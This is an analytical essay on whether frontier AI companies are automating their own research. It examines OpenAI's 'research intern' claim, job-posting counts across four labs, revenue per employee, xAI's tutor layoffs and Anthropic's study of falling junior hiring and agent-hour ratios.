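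OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the first target. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports how OpenAI defines the intern: people direct it and give it clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy an experienced researcher for several days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. It adds that the evidence is mostly about spending. There is no independent check on the claim, but the claim is fairly modest, since people still have to decide which tasks are worth doing and define them well.

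OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday. As eWeek points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, so it doesn't show that each researcher now does the work of four. If agents need people to direct them, hiring another researcher may let the company use more agents. OpenAI could therefore have an "intern" of this kind and still hire more researchers, particularly experienced ones.

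The argument's most obvious weakness is that much of the planned growth was outside research. Hiring salespeople shows that OpenAI expects to have something to sell, but it isn't evidence of whether people or AI will do the research.

A company competing to automate AI research may hire more researchers precisely because it thinks automation is near. Even fifteen months or two years of their work can be worth paying for, especially if it brings automation closer. Suppose 1,000 researchers would need 24 months to build an automated researcher. If progress is proportional to the number of people, 100 more would cut that to just under 22 months. At about $3 million a year each, roughly the average cost in the UK accounts, they would cost some $550 million. A two-month lead over Anthropic could well be worth more than that to OpenAI, whose annualised revenue reached about $50 billion later in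 2026. In practice, extra people rarely speed up a project in full proportion, and a shortage of compute might cancel the gain.

OpenAI may also miss its target date. If it gives itself an even chance of having an automated researcher by March 2028, it has to prepare for not having one by then, when it would badly need the people it had not hired. Hiring is also easier to reverse than the argument assumes, because employees receive their shares over several years and generally forfeit the rest if they leave.

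Finally, partial automation can increase the need for researchers if cheaper projects lead to enough additional research, as the staffing condition allows. OpenAI's engineers describe hiring criteria that are consistent with this, though they build products rather than do research. Akshay Nathan, who leads ChatGPT engineering, wants people who take responsibility for a whole product, not just individual coding tasks. Marsh wants to see a candidate's own contributions, not just work that AI agents generated.

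People at OpenAI don't agree on where this leads either. *The future of the firm*, an essay by two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, discusses how AI might enter a company's organisation chart and leaves open whether firms will shrink or widen.

Continued hiring does count against the belief that AI can already do all of a researcher's work more cheaply than a person, or will within a few months. A company sure of this would have little reason to recruit researchers at current pay levels. OpenAI doesn't make this claim, since its "intern" works under human direction.

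The argument will also get stronger as March 2028 approaches. A researcher who joins three months before the target can do little to bring it forward, so heavy research hiring in late 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with confidence in the date than hiring in 2026 was. Only research hiring would count, though, and total headcount doesn't separate researchers from other staff.

An essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is other evidence of what the company's leaders believe today. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published it alongside the September announcement. He warned that the acceleration of AI progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He may be wrong about the pace of progress, but a call for limits on his own industry is hard to explain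 as a sales pitch.

### Why revenue per employee doesn't measure research automation

Revenue per employee may seem more informative than headcount alone, which is ambiguous. Anthropic's prospectus lists its rise in revenue per employee alongside the share of its code that Claude writes. Mint interprets this as an attempt by Anthropic to present itself as a model of productivity for the AI age.

Revenue per employee is a flawed measure of research automation. If OpenAI dismissed all its researchers tomorrow, customers would keep paying for the existing models, so the ratio would jump at once even though no AI had taken over any research. A company could also automate much of its research while the ratio fell, because it had hired thousands of salespeople whose customers had not yet started paying.

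Revenue per employee is only loosely connected to how much of OpenAI's research is automated. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, in large part because customers were lukewarm about a new model, GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had been adding a dozen people a day on the way to 8,000, its revenue per employee would have dropped by about 10% in those two months, but that would not have meant that its researchers had gone back to writing code by hand.

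Much of the revenue also depends on compute. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion in 2025 on running its models for users, according to Sacra, and its gross margin was only 33%. When the company rents more chips and serves more customers with the same staff, revenue per employee rises, but the ratio does not include the higher compute costs.

Revenue per employee is even less reliable for comparing companies, because they count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the provider's share as an expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. If the partner takes $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and OpenAI records $80 for the same amount of work. Headcounts are also uncertain. Dividing Sacra's figure of $40 billion for OpenAI's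 annualised revenue in July 2026 by TrueUp's headcount gives about $5.7 million per employee. The Information's headcount gives $8.9 million, and Revelio Labs' count from the month before gives $4 million.

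## Job postings at four AI companies in March 2026

OpenAI's careers page gives a rough idea of which jobs it was trying to fill when its plan to reach 8,000 staff became public. Three days after the Financial Times report, Epoch AI published an analysis of open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, using listings from early March. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the listings by kind of work and compares some of the shares at OpenAI and Anthropic with those from a year earlier.

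| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Go-to-market was the largest category at both companies. Much of the growth came from technical jobs that involve helping customers adopt AI, such as "forward deployed engineer" and "solutions architect". These jobs made up more than half of OpenAI's go-to-market openings, so counting every engineering vacancy at OpenAI as research would badly overestimate its research hiring.

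Research roles made up 7% of OpenAI's job postings, which looks low for a company that was then six months from its deadline for an automated research intern. The share alone isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI needed few new researchers because AI was doing their work. That would require knowing how many research openings there were and whether the number was falling.

### Shares and counts

The number of research openings is the total number of openings multiplied by the research share. If the total triples while the share halves, research openings rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. A company might go from 20 research openings out of 100 to 30 out of 300. In general, research openings increase whenever

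new total / old total > old research share / new research share

Denain and Hutcheson don't report research's share of openings a year earlier, but we can estimate it from the growth in go-to-market roles. At Anthropic, roles outside go-to-market fell from 83% of openings to 69%. If research's share fell in proportion, it was about 14% a year earlier, and the number of research openings rose as long as total openings grew by more than 20%. The same calculation for OpenAI gives an earlier research share of 8% and a threshold of 14% for growth in total openings.

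Total openings seem to have grown much faster than that. Veritone (2026), a software company that publishes a quarterly count of AI jobs, found 656 openings at OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, up 47% from the previous quarter, and 439 at Anthropic, up 50%. Veritone doesn't say what it counts as an AI job, but its OpenAI figure is close to OpenAI's total of about 700 listings. That total is calculated from Denain and Hutcheson, who found 21 openings for work on OpenAI's own chips and put them at 3% of its listings.

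Research openings therefore probably rose at both companies over the year, although research may also have lost share to other categories. If research made up 20% of Anthropic's openings in early 2025, total openings would have had to grow by two thirds to keep the number of research openings constant.

Counts also change how the companies compare. The table uses Denain and Hutcheson's shares for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Veritone's total for Anthropic. The DeepMind figures are less reliable and include safety work as research. They come from *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website that collected job listings in May.

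| Company | Research share | Total openings | Research openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7% | about 700 | about 50 |
| Anthropic | 12% | about 440 | about 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | about 67 | 26 |

DeepMind has by far the highest share of research jobs among its postings, but the fewest research openings. Its share is high largely because Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini, so DeepMind has almost no sales jobs to advertise. OpenAI's share is low because it has to build its own sales force. Neither share reflects how much of the research AI is doing.

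### Other counts of the same careers pages

An independent count, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, probably dates from the end of 2025. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the careers pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It found only seven research openings at OpenAI, across ten named research teams. The March figures imply about 50.

OpenAI may have advertised 40 more research jobs between the two counts, but a difference in categories is the more likely explanation. In the earlier count, go-to-market jobs made up about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above the March figures. Joining the two counts into one series would show OpenAI's go-to-market share falling by 12 percentage points within a few months and its research openings increasing sevenfold, but both changes could come entirely from how two people sorted the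 same kinds of jobs.

Later counts broadly support the March shares. In May, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* reported 195 go-to-market openings at OpenAI, or 29%, and 130 at Anthropic, which works out to about 30%. Totals are harder to reconcile. The job board behind RocketList's *The AI Hiring Index* lists 952 openings at OpenAI, compared with Veritone's 656, but only 383 at Anthropic, compared with 439. The lower count for Anthropic is weak evidence of slower hiring, since the two sites may include different listings.

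A consistent series would solve most of these problems. According to *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings, which it last updated on 25 November 2026. An analyst could use the archive to apply one set of categories throughout and report counts as well as shares.

### What a snapshot misses

Even a perfect count of listings on one day measures unfilled jobs, not the number of people a company hires. Anthropic added roughly 3,340 people in the year to September 2026, or about 280 a month, with around 400 jobs on its careers page at a time. If every new employee came through a listing and every listing produced one hire, all the listings would have had to be replaced about every six weeks. A single day's count would then include only about an eighth of the year's openings. If listings stayed up for three months, each must have produced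 about two hires, or half the new staff must have been hired without a listing. The careers page doesn't show which of these happened.

A snapshot also overcounts jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose a company hires ten researchers and ten salespeople every month, and a research listing stays up for three weeks while a sales listing stays up for nine. On a typical day, its careers page will list about seven research openings and 21 sales openings. Research makes up half of the hires but only a quarter of the postings. If sales jobs became harder to fill, research's share of postings would fall further, even if the company still hired the same number of people for each role.

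How long listings stay up can change a lot in a short time. In spring 2025, LinkUp's *This Week in Jobs Data* reported that the time TikTok's listings stayed up had risen from 45 days to 130 since the US election the previous November, while the number of open listings stayed mostly steady. If each listing led to one hire, TikTok was hiring at only about a third of its earlier pace. LinkUp thought TikTok's uncertain future in the United States was putting applicants off. A frontier developer's listings might stay up longer for an equally ordinary reason, such as a rival making better offers.

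The number of hires per listing can also change. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) finds that postings across the whole economy are producing fewer hires. If that is also true of AI companies, the rapid growth in their openings overstates the growth in their hiring.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles* notes that its count misses jobs filled through moves within the company, private recruitment, or buying a startup mainly to get its staff. A company could move 50 engineers from a product team to research, or buy a startup with 30 researchers, without posting any research jobs. Companies probably use these routes more for senior researchers than for salespeople, so research is probably a larger share of hiring than of postings, but outsiders can't tell how much larger.

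### Scientists, engineers and experience

If AI takes over implementation first, openings for research engineers should fall relative to openings for research scientists. That ratio would be more useful than the research share, because growth in sales jobs doesn't affect it. But neither Denain and Hutcheson's count nor the others separate the two jobs, so there is no published trend to compare with the prediction.

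Job titles would not reliably separate research jobs from product jobs, so an analyst would have to read the descriptions. One of OpenAI's openings for a "Research Engineer" involved making AI models run on a portable consumer device, which is closer to product development than to a research engineer's work on a new frontier model.

The trend across the whole economy goes the other way. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* (2026) finds that postings for research scientists fell by 25% over two years, while those for AI engineers and AI project coordinators together rose by 33%. But most research scientists don't work on AI, and most AI engineers don't work at frontier developers. Postings for engineers probably rose because thousands of ordinary companies were installing AI, which doesn't bear on who does the research at OpenAI.

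Required experience is easier to extract from a job description than the type of work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, compared technical openings at American and Chinese AI companies in June. The American companies asked for at least 5.5 years of experience on average and the Chinese companies for 1.6. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the Chinese government's support for campus recruitment. Another part comes from how they treated postings that gave no number. If only postings with an explicit requirement count, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years. Chinese companies use AI too, so the gap is weak evidence that AI now does the work of beginners.

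A change over time at one company would be better evidence, because the institutions around it change little. According to NDTV, Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that postings for junior staff fell particularly sharply after December 2025, while technical hiring grew in absolute terms.

Research on other employers also suggests that AI would affect the mix of postings before the total. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in postings at American firms or industries that had adopted more AI, though they looked only at totals, not particular occupations. The economists Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu studied the mix of jobs in 77.8 million postings from 2021 to mid-2025. According to a summary of their working paper in LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, the employers most exposed to AI did not necessarily post fewer jobs, but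 they cut the share of jobs that were easiest to automate and advertised more that needed judgement and communication.

### New products are easier to see than automation

Postings are much better evidence of what a company is starting to build. OpenAI's 21 chip openings strongly suggest a serious chip programme, because a company has little other reason to recruit chip engineers. Anthropic was not developing its own chips and had no such openings. It was hiring people to oversee data centres that outside firms design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

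OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device, including one for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer" to work on imaging for a portable, battery-powered product. Another mentioned custom chips, and two jobs in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture the device. OpenAI also had seven robotics openings. DeepMind had nine, and Denain and Hutcheson infer from them that it was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

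This works because the company has to tell applicants what the job involves. A single listing can be enough, however many people are hired through it. Automation, by contrast, would appear mainly as jobs that a company doesn't post, and there are many reasons for not posting a job. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles* offers three explanations for OpenAI's seven research openings: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or it had finished the research and was concentrating on products. The author prefers the third because OpenAI also had 31 openings for product engineers. But a company would also hire product engineers if its research teams were full, if it recruited researchers privately, or if it had automated some of their work.

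Missing listings can mislead even about a company's products. In the same count, DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with openings in the "Hardware & Silicon" category, but OpenAI was hiring camera and connectivity engineers, which was the basis for a prediction that it would make a device. By March, Denain and Hutcheson found dozens of hardware openings at OpenAI. Some may have been new, but the earlier count had evidently put at least a few hardware jobs in another category.

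Postings can also show which inputs a company is short of. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised for people to work on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The tasks take place in simulated environments that someone has to build. One Anthropic team built them and managed outside suppliers, and another, called Universes, made very realistic ones in which agents could practise long tasks. OpenAI was recruiting for a team that develops training methods using simulators, automatically generated feedback, and models that learn by competing against themselves.

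Building environments is AI R&D, and a participant at the CSET workshop reported that AI tools already do some of it. Companies would post these openings whether the tools worked well for most environments or only for simple ones. If the tools have made environments so easy to build that companies want far more of them, companies may need more people to design and check them, even though each one takes less human time. If the tools are good enough only for simple environments, companies still need people to build the rest.

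### Training-data work at xAI

Improvements in AI may also change whom a company employs to produce training data. Models learn from simulated environments and from people who label data, write example answers and judge the model's attempts. Of the four companies, only xAI openly advertised such jobs in March 2026, with 27 openings in what it calls human data. Denain and Hutcheson infer that xAI prefers to keep this work in-house, while the other companies outsource it or recruit less visibly. If AI took over labelling for OpenAI, the job losses might therefore be at a supplier, and OpenAI's careers page would not change.

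xAI calls the people who do this work AI tutors, and in 2025 they were its largest team. That September, it laid off at least 500 of them, according to a Business Insider report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. The Decoder reports that this was a third of the team. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* describes screenshots consistent with that figure, in which membership of the tutors' chat channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000.

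In the email to staff, xAI said that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors and would expand its specialist team faster. The company said publicly that it planned to increase the number of specialists tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance. There is good evidence for the layoffs, but it is unclear whether xAI reached the tenfold increase. It didn't say how many specialists it started with, and 27 openings could lead to 27 hires or several hundred.

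One possible explanation is that AI had taken over the generalists' work. A model can compare two everyday answers or describe a picture far more cheaply than a person can, and OpenAI's opening for work on automatically generated feedback shows that a competitor was pursuing this kind of method. The other is that the training tasks had become harder. Once a chatbot handles everyday questions well, a generalist can teach it little more about them. A generalist also won't notice a subtle mistake in its answer about a drug interaction or a company's accounts, so that work has to go to someone who knows the subject.

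The second explanation fits xAI's actions better. Just before the layoffs, the company made tutors take skills tests to decide their future roles, which makes sense if it was looking for expertise. xAI said it wanted to give its chatbot, Grok, deeper knowledge of particular fields. Automated labelling could explain the cuts, but not why xAI wanted so many more specialists. Neither the part of the email that Gulf News quotes nor the company's public statement mentions AI doing the tutors' work, although a company might prefer not to mention it.

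Both explanations could be true, since AI progress can make simple human labels unnecessary while making expert ones more valuable. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether xAI still used large numbers of simple labels after September 2025 and, if so, whether they came from AI or from cheaper contractors. Later cuts among the specialists would be stronger evidence of automated labelling, especially if Grok kept improving in their subjects. But xAI might also make those cuts to save money, or because it found that expert labels didn't help much.

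## Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Outsiders can't tell why xAI cut its tutors without the company's internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic published findings from its own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes how hiring and daily work changed as employees handed more of their tasks to Claude agents. It finds that junior people make up a shrinking share of the company's technical staff and attributes this to AI.

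Two of the four authors, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, are economists at Anthropic. The other two, according to NDTV, are Nathan Wilmers, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon, a senior data scientist at a research lab of the software company Atlassian. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the fullest list of their material: employment records, logs of Claude use, measures of output, calendars, internal messages, staff surveys and the scorecards that interviewers fill in about job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees, enough to illustrate a change but too few to show how common it was. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

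### A smaller share of a larger staff

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% among all its technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, stresses that these are shares, not counts. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year. Technical hiring kept growing, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, so the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56%.

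Combining these percentages with the headcounts in Anthropic's stock market filing gives a rough idea of the numbers of people.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,960 | 5,300 | 2.7-fold |
| Non-technical staff | 760 | 2,330 | 3.1-fold |
| Technical staff | 1,200 | 2,970 | 2.5-fold |
| Junior technical staff | at most 250 | about 415 | at least 1.7-fold |

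The first figure for junior staff assumes that their share was no higher in September 2025 than in early 2025, when it was 21%. Even so, Anthropic employed about two thirds more junior technical staff at the end of the year than at the start. The number of juniors it hired may have risen too. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but the number hired fell only if total technical hiring less than tripled. The study's statement that technical hiring "continued growing in absolute terms" doesn't show whether it tripled.

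TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* concludes that hiring as a whole seems to have dropped because of AI. It relies on a remark in Anthropic's study that the company has hired less per dollar of revenue than an earlier generation of large technology companies. But Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, so hiring per dollar could fall sharply even though the company was hiring faster than ever.

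"Junior" seems to mean the bottom of Anthropic's own scale of job levels, since the study refers to "lower band" positions. Other companies have different scales, and an employee who is promoted leaves the junior group without leaving Anthropic. The "technical" category is broader than research staff, and the published junior shares don't separate researchers from other technical staff.

Automation may have caused part of the fall in the technical share. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that non-technical employees went from two coding sessions with agents a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three or four hours. Without Claude, the representative might have asked an engineer to build them but more likely would have done without. Claude saved engineering time only in the first case,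 so the number of sessions is a poor guide to how many engineers Anthropic didn't need. A surge in customers would have lowered the technical share even without automation, since the company needed people to sell to them.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The study reports the decline in junior hiring alongside a rapid increase in the work that agents do. According to Financial Express, by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 hours for every employee hour in the research organisations.

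Token Runner calculates agent hours by adding up the running time of sessions that an employee was directing, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes. It calculates human hours by multiplying headcount by an assumed 40 hours a week. The six-hour figure excludes agents that run with nobody directing them, so in that respect the ratio is too low.

In other respects the ratio may be too high. Employees who describe constant pressure to move fast probably work more than 40 hours. If the true average were 55, the ratio would be 4.4 to one. Waiting time matters more, because Anthropic also found that agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. If waits of under 30 minutes count towards the six agent hours and make up 80% of them, agents actually worked only about 1.2 hours for each employee hour. The true figure lies between 1.2 and six, depending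 on how much of the waiting the 30-minute rule removed. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to one human workday can't be compared with Anthropic's unless OpenAI treats waiting in the same way.

Press accounts also differ on when agents overtook people. 华尔街见闻 gives March 2026 and says this includes agents working on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives May. Both could be right if May was when employee-directed sessions alone exceeded human hours.

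Agent hours also don't measure how much useful work the agents did. The ratio does show that Anthropic's use of agents grew quickly over the months when junior hiring fell, but many other things at the company also grew quickly then, including its revenue, sales force and share value.

### Why people became the bottleneck

Anthropic's study concludes from the waiting that human attention now limits how much agents produce. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, is one employee's description of the experience. According to the study's summary, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Financial Express gives higher estimates for sales staff (35 hours a week) and finance staff (43 hours), and an estimate of 424 hours for engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours,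 so engineers and researchers must leave most of the output unread or have other agents check it.

Anthropic's study uses "meta-work" to mean managing agents by writing standing instructions, building tools to monitor them, and setting up agents to review one another. Meta-work's share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much larger claim because employees also spend time in meetings and away from Claude. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the rise is 16%.

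The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it first appears. Idle agents use little compute, so a sensible employee will start several and attend to each in turn. Someone who divides her time evenly among five agents, each of which works only while she is dealing with it, leaves every one of them waiting 80% of the time. That would be true whether or not the company was short of people. The waiting shows that agents are plentiful compared with employees' attention. Showing that attention limits the company's research would also require ruling out compute as the limit, since experiments use large amounts of it.

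If they are right, though, a company that is short of attention has a reason to hire more people, including junior ones, because each new employee could direct more agents. Anthropic did hire more people, but its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise in one field. Directing an agent usually involves noticing when a plausible answer is wrong. In Anthropic's earlier internal survey, from August 2025, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", of the kind a very talented junior engineer might suggest. On this view, a beginner who can't see the danger does little to relieve the shortage of attention, even if he can run five agents at once.

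The evidence on hiring criteria comes partly from the scorecards of thousands of employees, which Anthropic coded automatically. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% of technical assessments in 2024 to about 15% in 2026, and from 7% to 28% for non-technical roles. Mentions of judgement are harder to interpret, because interviewers look for it more in experienced candidates than in new graduates. If a company starts hiring a larger share of senior people, its interviewers will mention judgement more often even if managers' views of what each job requires haven't changed. Comparing the scorecards of candidates for the same level would remove this problem.

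### How the authors connect the decline to AI

The most direct evidence comes from managers who hire. In April 2026, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers told Anthropic that they were hiring less because of AI. Managers may have a fair idea of how many people their teams would have hired without Claude, which headcounts can't show.

The answers don't show how much less, however. If all managers hired equal numbers and a third of them cut their hiring by 30%, total hiring would fall by only 10%. These cuts alone also couldn't have reduced the junior share of hires from 27% to 9%. If 27% of each manager's hires were junior, and a third of the managers stopped hiring juniors and left those jobs unfilled, the junior share would drop to about 20%. If they filled those jobs with senior people instead, it would drop to 18%, but they wouldn't be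 hiring less.

Something must also have changed among the other managers. In the same survey, a majority said that because of AI they were hiring for a different set of skills. A manager who turns a junior vacancy into a senior one would give that answer, and if most managers did so, the share could fall as far as it did. But "a different set of skills" covers many things besides seniority. Employees at a company that makes AI and urges them to use it for everything may also credit AI with decisions they would have made anyway.

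According to the interviews, teams that relied heavily on Claude found that it could take over routine coding and bug-hunting, and core technical departments began discussing whether they needed fewer juniors in January 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that the effect was especially strong for performance engineers, who make software run faster and use less compute. One interviewee said that the kind of person the team needed had changed almost overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had given lower-level hiring less priority.

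These accounts fit a fall that sped up after December 2025 better than one that began in early 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some of the earlier fall may have happened because staff needed less help with small tasks. But one senior engineer in the survey thought the tools were making junior engineers more productive and bolder in what they took on, which should have made them more attractive to hire.

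#### Comparing roles by their use of Claude

Wilmers and colleagues also compare roles within Anthropic. In the roles where people use Claude for more complex work, the number of junior employees grew more slowly. This comparison is valuable because all roles share the company's reputation, share price and growth, and anything that affected hiring equally across roles would not produce a difference between them.

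The link between complex Claude use and low junior growth could still run the other way. Experienced engineers take on harder problems, so a team with few juniors will give Claude more complex work, whatever the reason it has few juniors. Other differences between roles could also produce the link. For example, if performance engineering had always needed deep knowledge of chips, and Anthropic expanded it in 2026 by recruiting specialists from chip companies, the role would have complex Claude use and little junior growth without the first causing the second.

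Anthropic has the records to do a stronger version of this analysis, which would rank roles by their use of Claude in early 2025 and track junior and senior hiring in each. If junior and senior hiring moved together until agents improved, then diverged most in the roles that used Claude most, that would largely rule out the explanation that senior teams simply give Claude harder work.

The survey allows a crude comparison of the same kind. Research organisations had the higher ratio of agent hours to human hours, at 19 to one, and machine-learning managers were more likely than software managers to report hiring less. AI would produce this pattern if it reduced hiring, but with only two groups it could easily be a coincidence.

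#### The effect on output

The study's most careful test looked at output rather than hiring. Output per person rose in every role the study measured between December 2025 and May 2026, Financial Express reports.

| Role | Measure of output per person | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | code commits | 5.1-fold |
| Data scientists | data queries | 3.1-fold |
| Legal staff | contracts processed | 3.1-fold |
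| Salespeople | deals closed | 1.7-fold |
| Recruiters | hires | 1.4-fold |
| Accounts payable | invoices processed | 1.4-fold |

Some of this would have happened without AI. Salespeople close more deals when more customers want the product, and recruiters make more hires when the company has more vacancies. The number of commits, or batches of changes that engineers save to the shared code, seems to depend less on demand. But engineers can divide the same work into more commits, and Anthropic's study warns that more code is not necessarily better or more useful to the business.

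To separate the effect of AI from everything else, the authors followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet done so. In outline, they estimated

commits by engineer i in month t = aᵢ + bₜ + c × (1 if i has adopted agents by month t, otherwise 0) + error

The term aᵢ is the engineer's usual level of output, so the method doesn't attribute to agents the higher output of people who always write a lot of code. The term bₜ removes anything that affected all engineers in a given month, such as a product launch. The effect of adopting agents, after both adjustments, is c. If adopters went from 20 commits a month to 60 while the others went from 20 to 30, the estimate would be 30 extra commits, which is the adopters' increase of 40 minus the others' increase of 10.

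The study found a sharp and statistically significant rise. It also compared code written by agents with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. The two were about equally likely to be deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is some reassurance about quality, although badly structured code can survive much longer before it causes trouble.

The method can't correct for an engineer who starts using agents just as she begins a large project, which would have raised her output anyway. The study acknowledges that adoption isn't random. The 74 people who haven't adopted agents are also an unusual group. At a company that presses everyone to use Claude, they may have jobs in which nobody commits much code.

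Agents very probably raise how much code an engineer produces. But as the staffing condition shows, higher output per person can lead a company to hire more people or fewer. There is also no obvious reason why it should reduce hiring of juniors in particular, unless agents do more of a junior's job than of a senior's. The study relies on the managers and the comparison of roles for evidence that they do.

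### A company about to sell its shares

The Guardian reported on 23 October that outside researchers were sceptical of the motives behind the study and of its framing. According to Bot Mutiny, the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The public version of the company's prospectus appeared on 26 October, ten days after the study.

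The study might help Anthropic sell shares. Investors will pay more for a company if its product can do the work of staff, and Anthropic presents itself as the place where this has gone furthest. The study calls Anthropic's workforce "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents" and describes hypothetical one-person companies whose founders direct swarms of agents and earn billions, though neither description was necessary to report what happened to junior hiring.

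On the other hand, the study includes plenty that would not help Anthropic sell its products. It says that none of the company's measures for protecting its staff directly address the slowdown in junior hiring, and that protecting existing employees does not help people it never hired. It calls for government spending on retraining and income support, and cautions that other employers can't copy many of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic's economists have not tended to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs, either. Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory, a co-author of the study, had so far seen no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. He found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate.

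Anthropic's commercial motive is therefore a better reason to doubt its choice of figures than to doubt their accuracy. Anthropic published the junior share but not the number of juniors it hired, and commits per engineer but not the number of successful research projects. A sceptic might well find the unpublished figures more useful.

A larger objection is that a manager with enough experienced applicants may stop hiring beginners even if Claude can't write code. Anthropic in 2026 could recruit almost anyone. Its shares had made early employees rich, and experienced engineers who would once have thought a startup too risky had good reason to apply.

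Growth gave the company another reason to hire fewer junior engineers. Junior engineers learn from colleagues who know the codebase, and at least 63% of the workforce in September 2026 had joined within the past year. Anthropic might reasonably wait before taking on many more people who need teaching. If this explains the decline, junior hiring should recover once growth slows, whereas it should not if Claude has replaced the work.

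Internal moves also make it harder to trace how automation affects hiring. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that used to write short pieces of copy, including the greetings on Claude's website. Once AI could write them, the team moved on to prompting agents and building tests of Claude. People who move this way may fill openings that would otherwise have gone to new junior staff. In that case, automation in one department reduces junior hiring in another, and a comparison of roles would link the reduction to the wrong kind of work.

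These explanations could all be true at once, but the comparison of roles is weak evidence against the ones that apply to the whole company. For example, the ability to attract senior people should have changed hiring in every department. The size of the effect may have differed between departments, though, because Anthropic's offers probably appealed more to experienced machine-learning engineers than to experienced accountants.

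### Beginners were losing ground elsewhere already

Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence of automated work because beginners were already faring poorly at other technology companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks hiring in the industry, found that new graduates' share of hires at the biggest technology companies fell by more than half between 2019 and 2024, before Claude Code and other capable coding agents existed. In its 2026 report, SignalFire found that entry-level hiring at twelve such companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, was about 65% below its 2019 level, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026).

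Software engineering shows the same pattern over a shorter period. The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) uses data from the firm Live Data Technologies on people hired within a year of graduating. At larger American technology companies, their share of engineering hires fell from nearly three in ten in 2023 to one in ten in 2025. Anthropic's figure, which uses a different definition, fell from 27% to 9%. The other companies made almost the same change about a year and a half before Anthropic did, and most of them had much weaker AI when they began.

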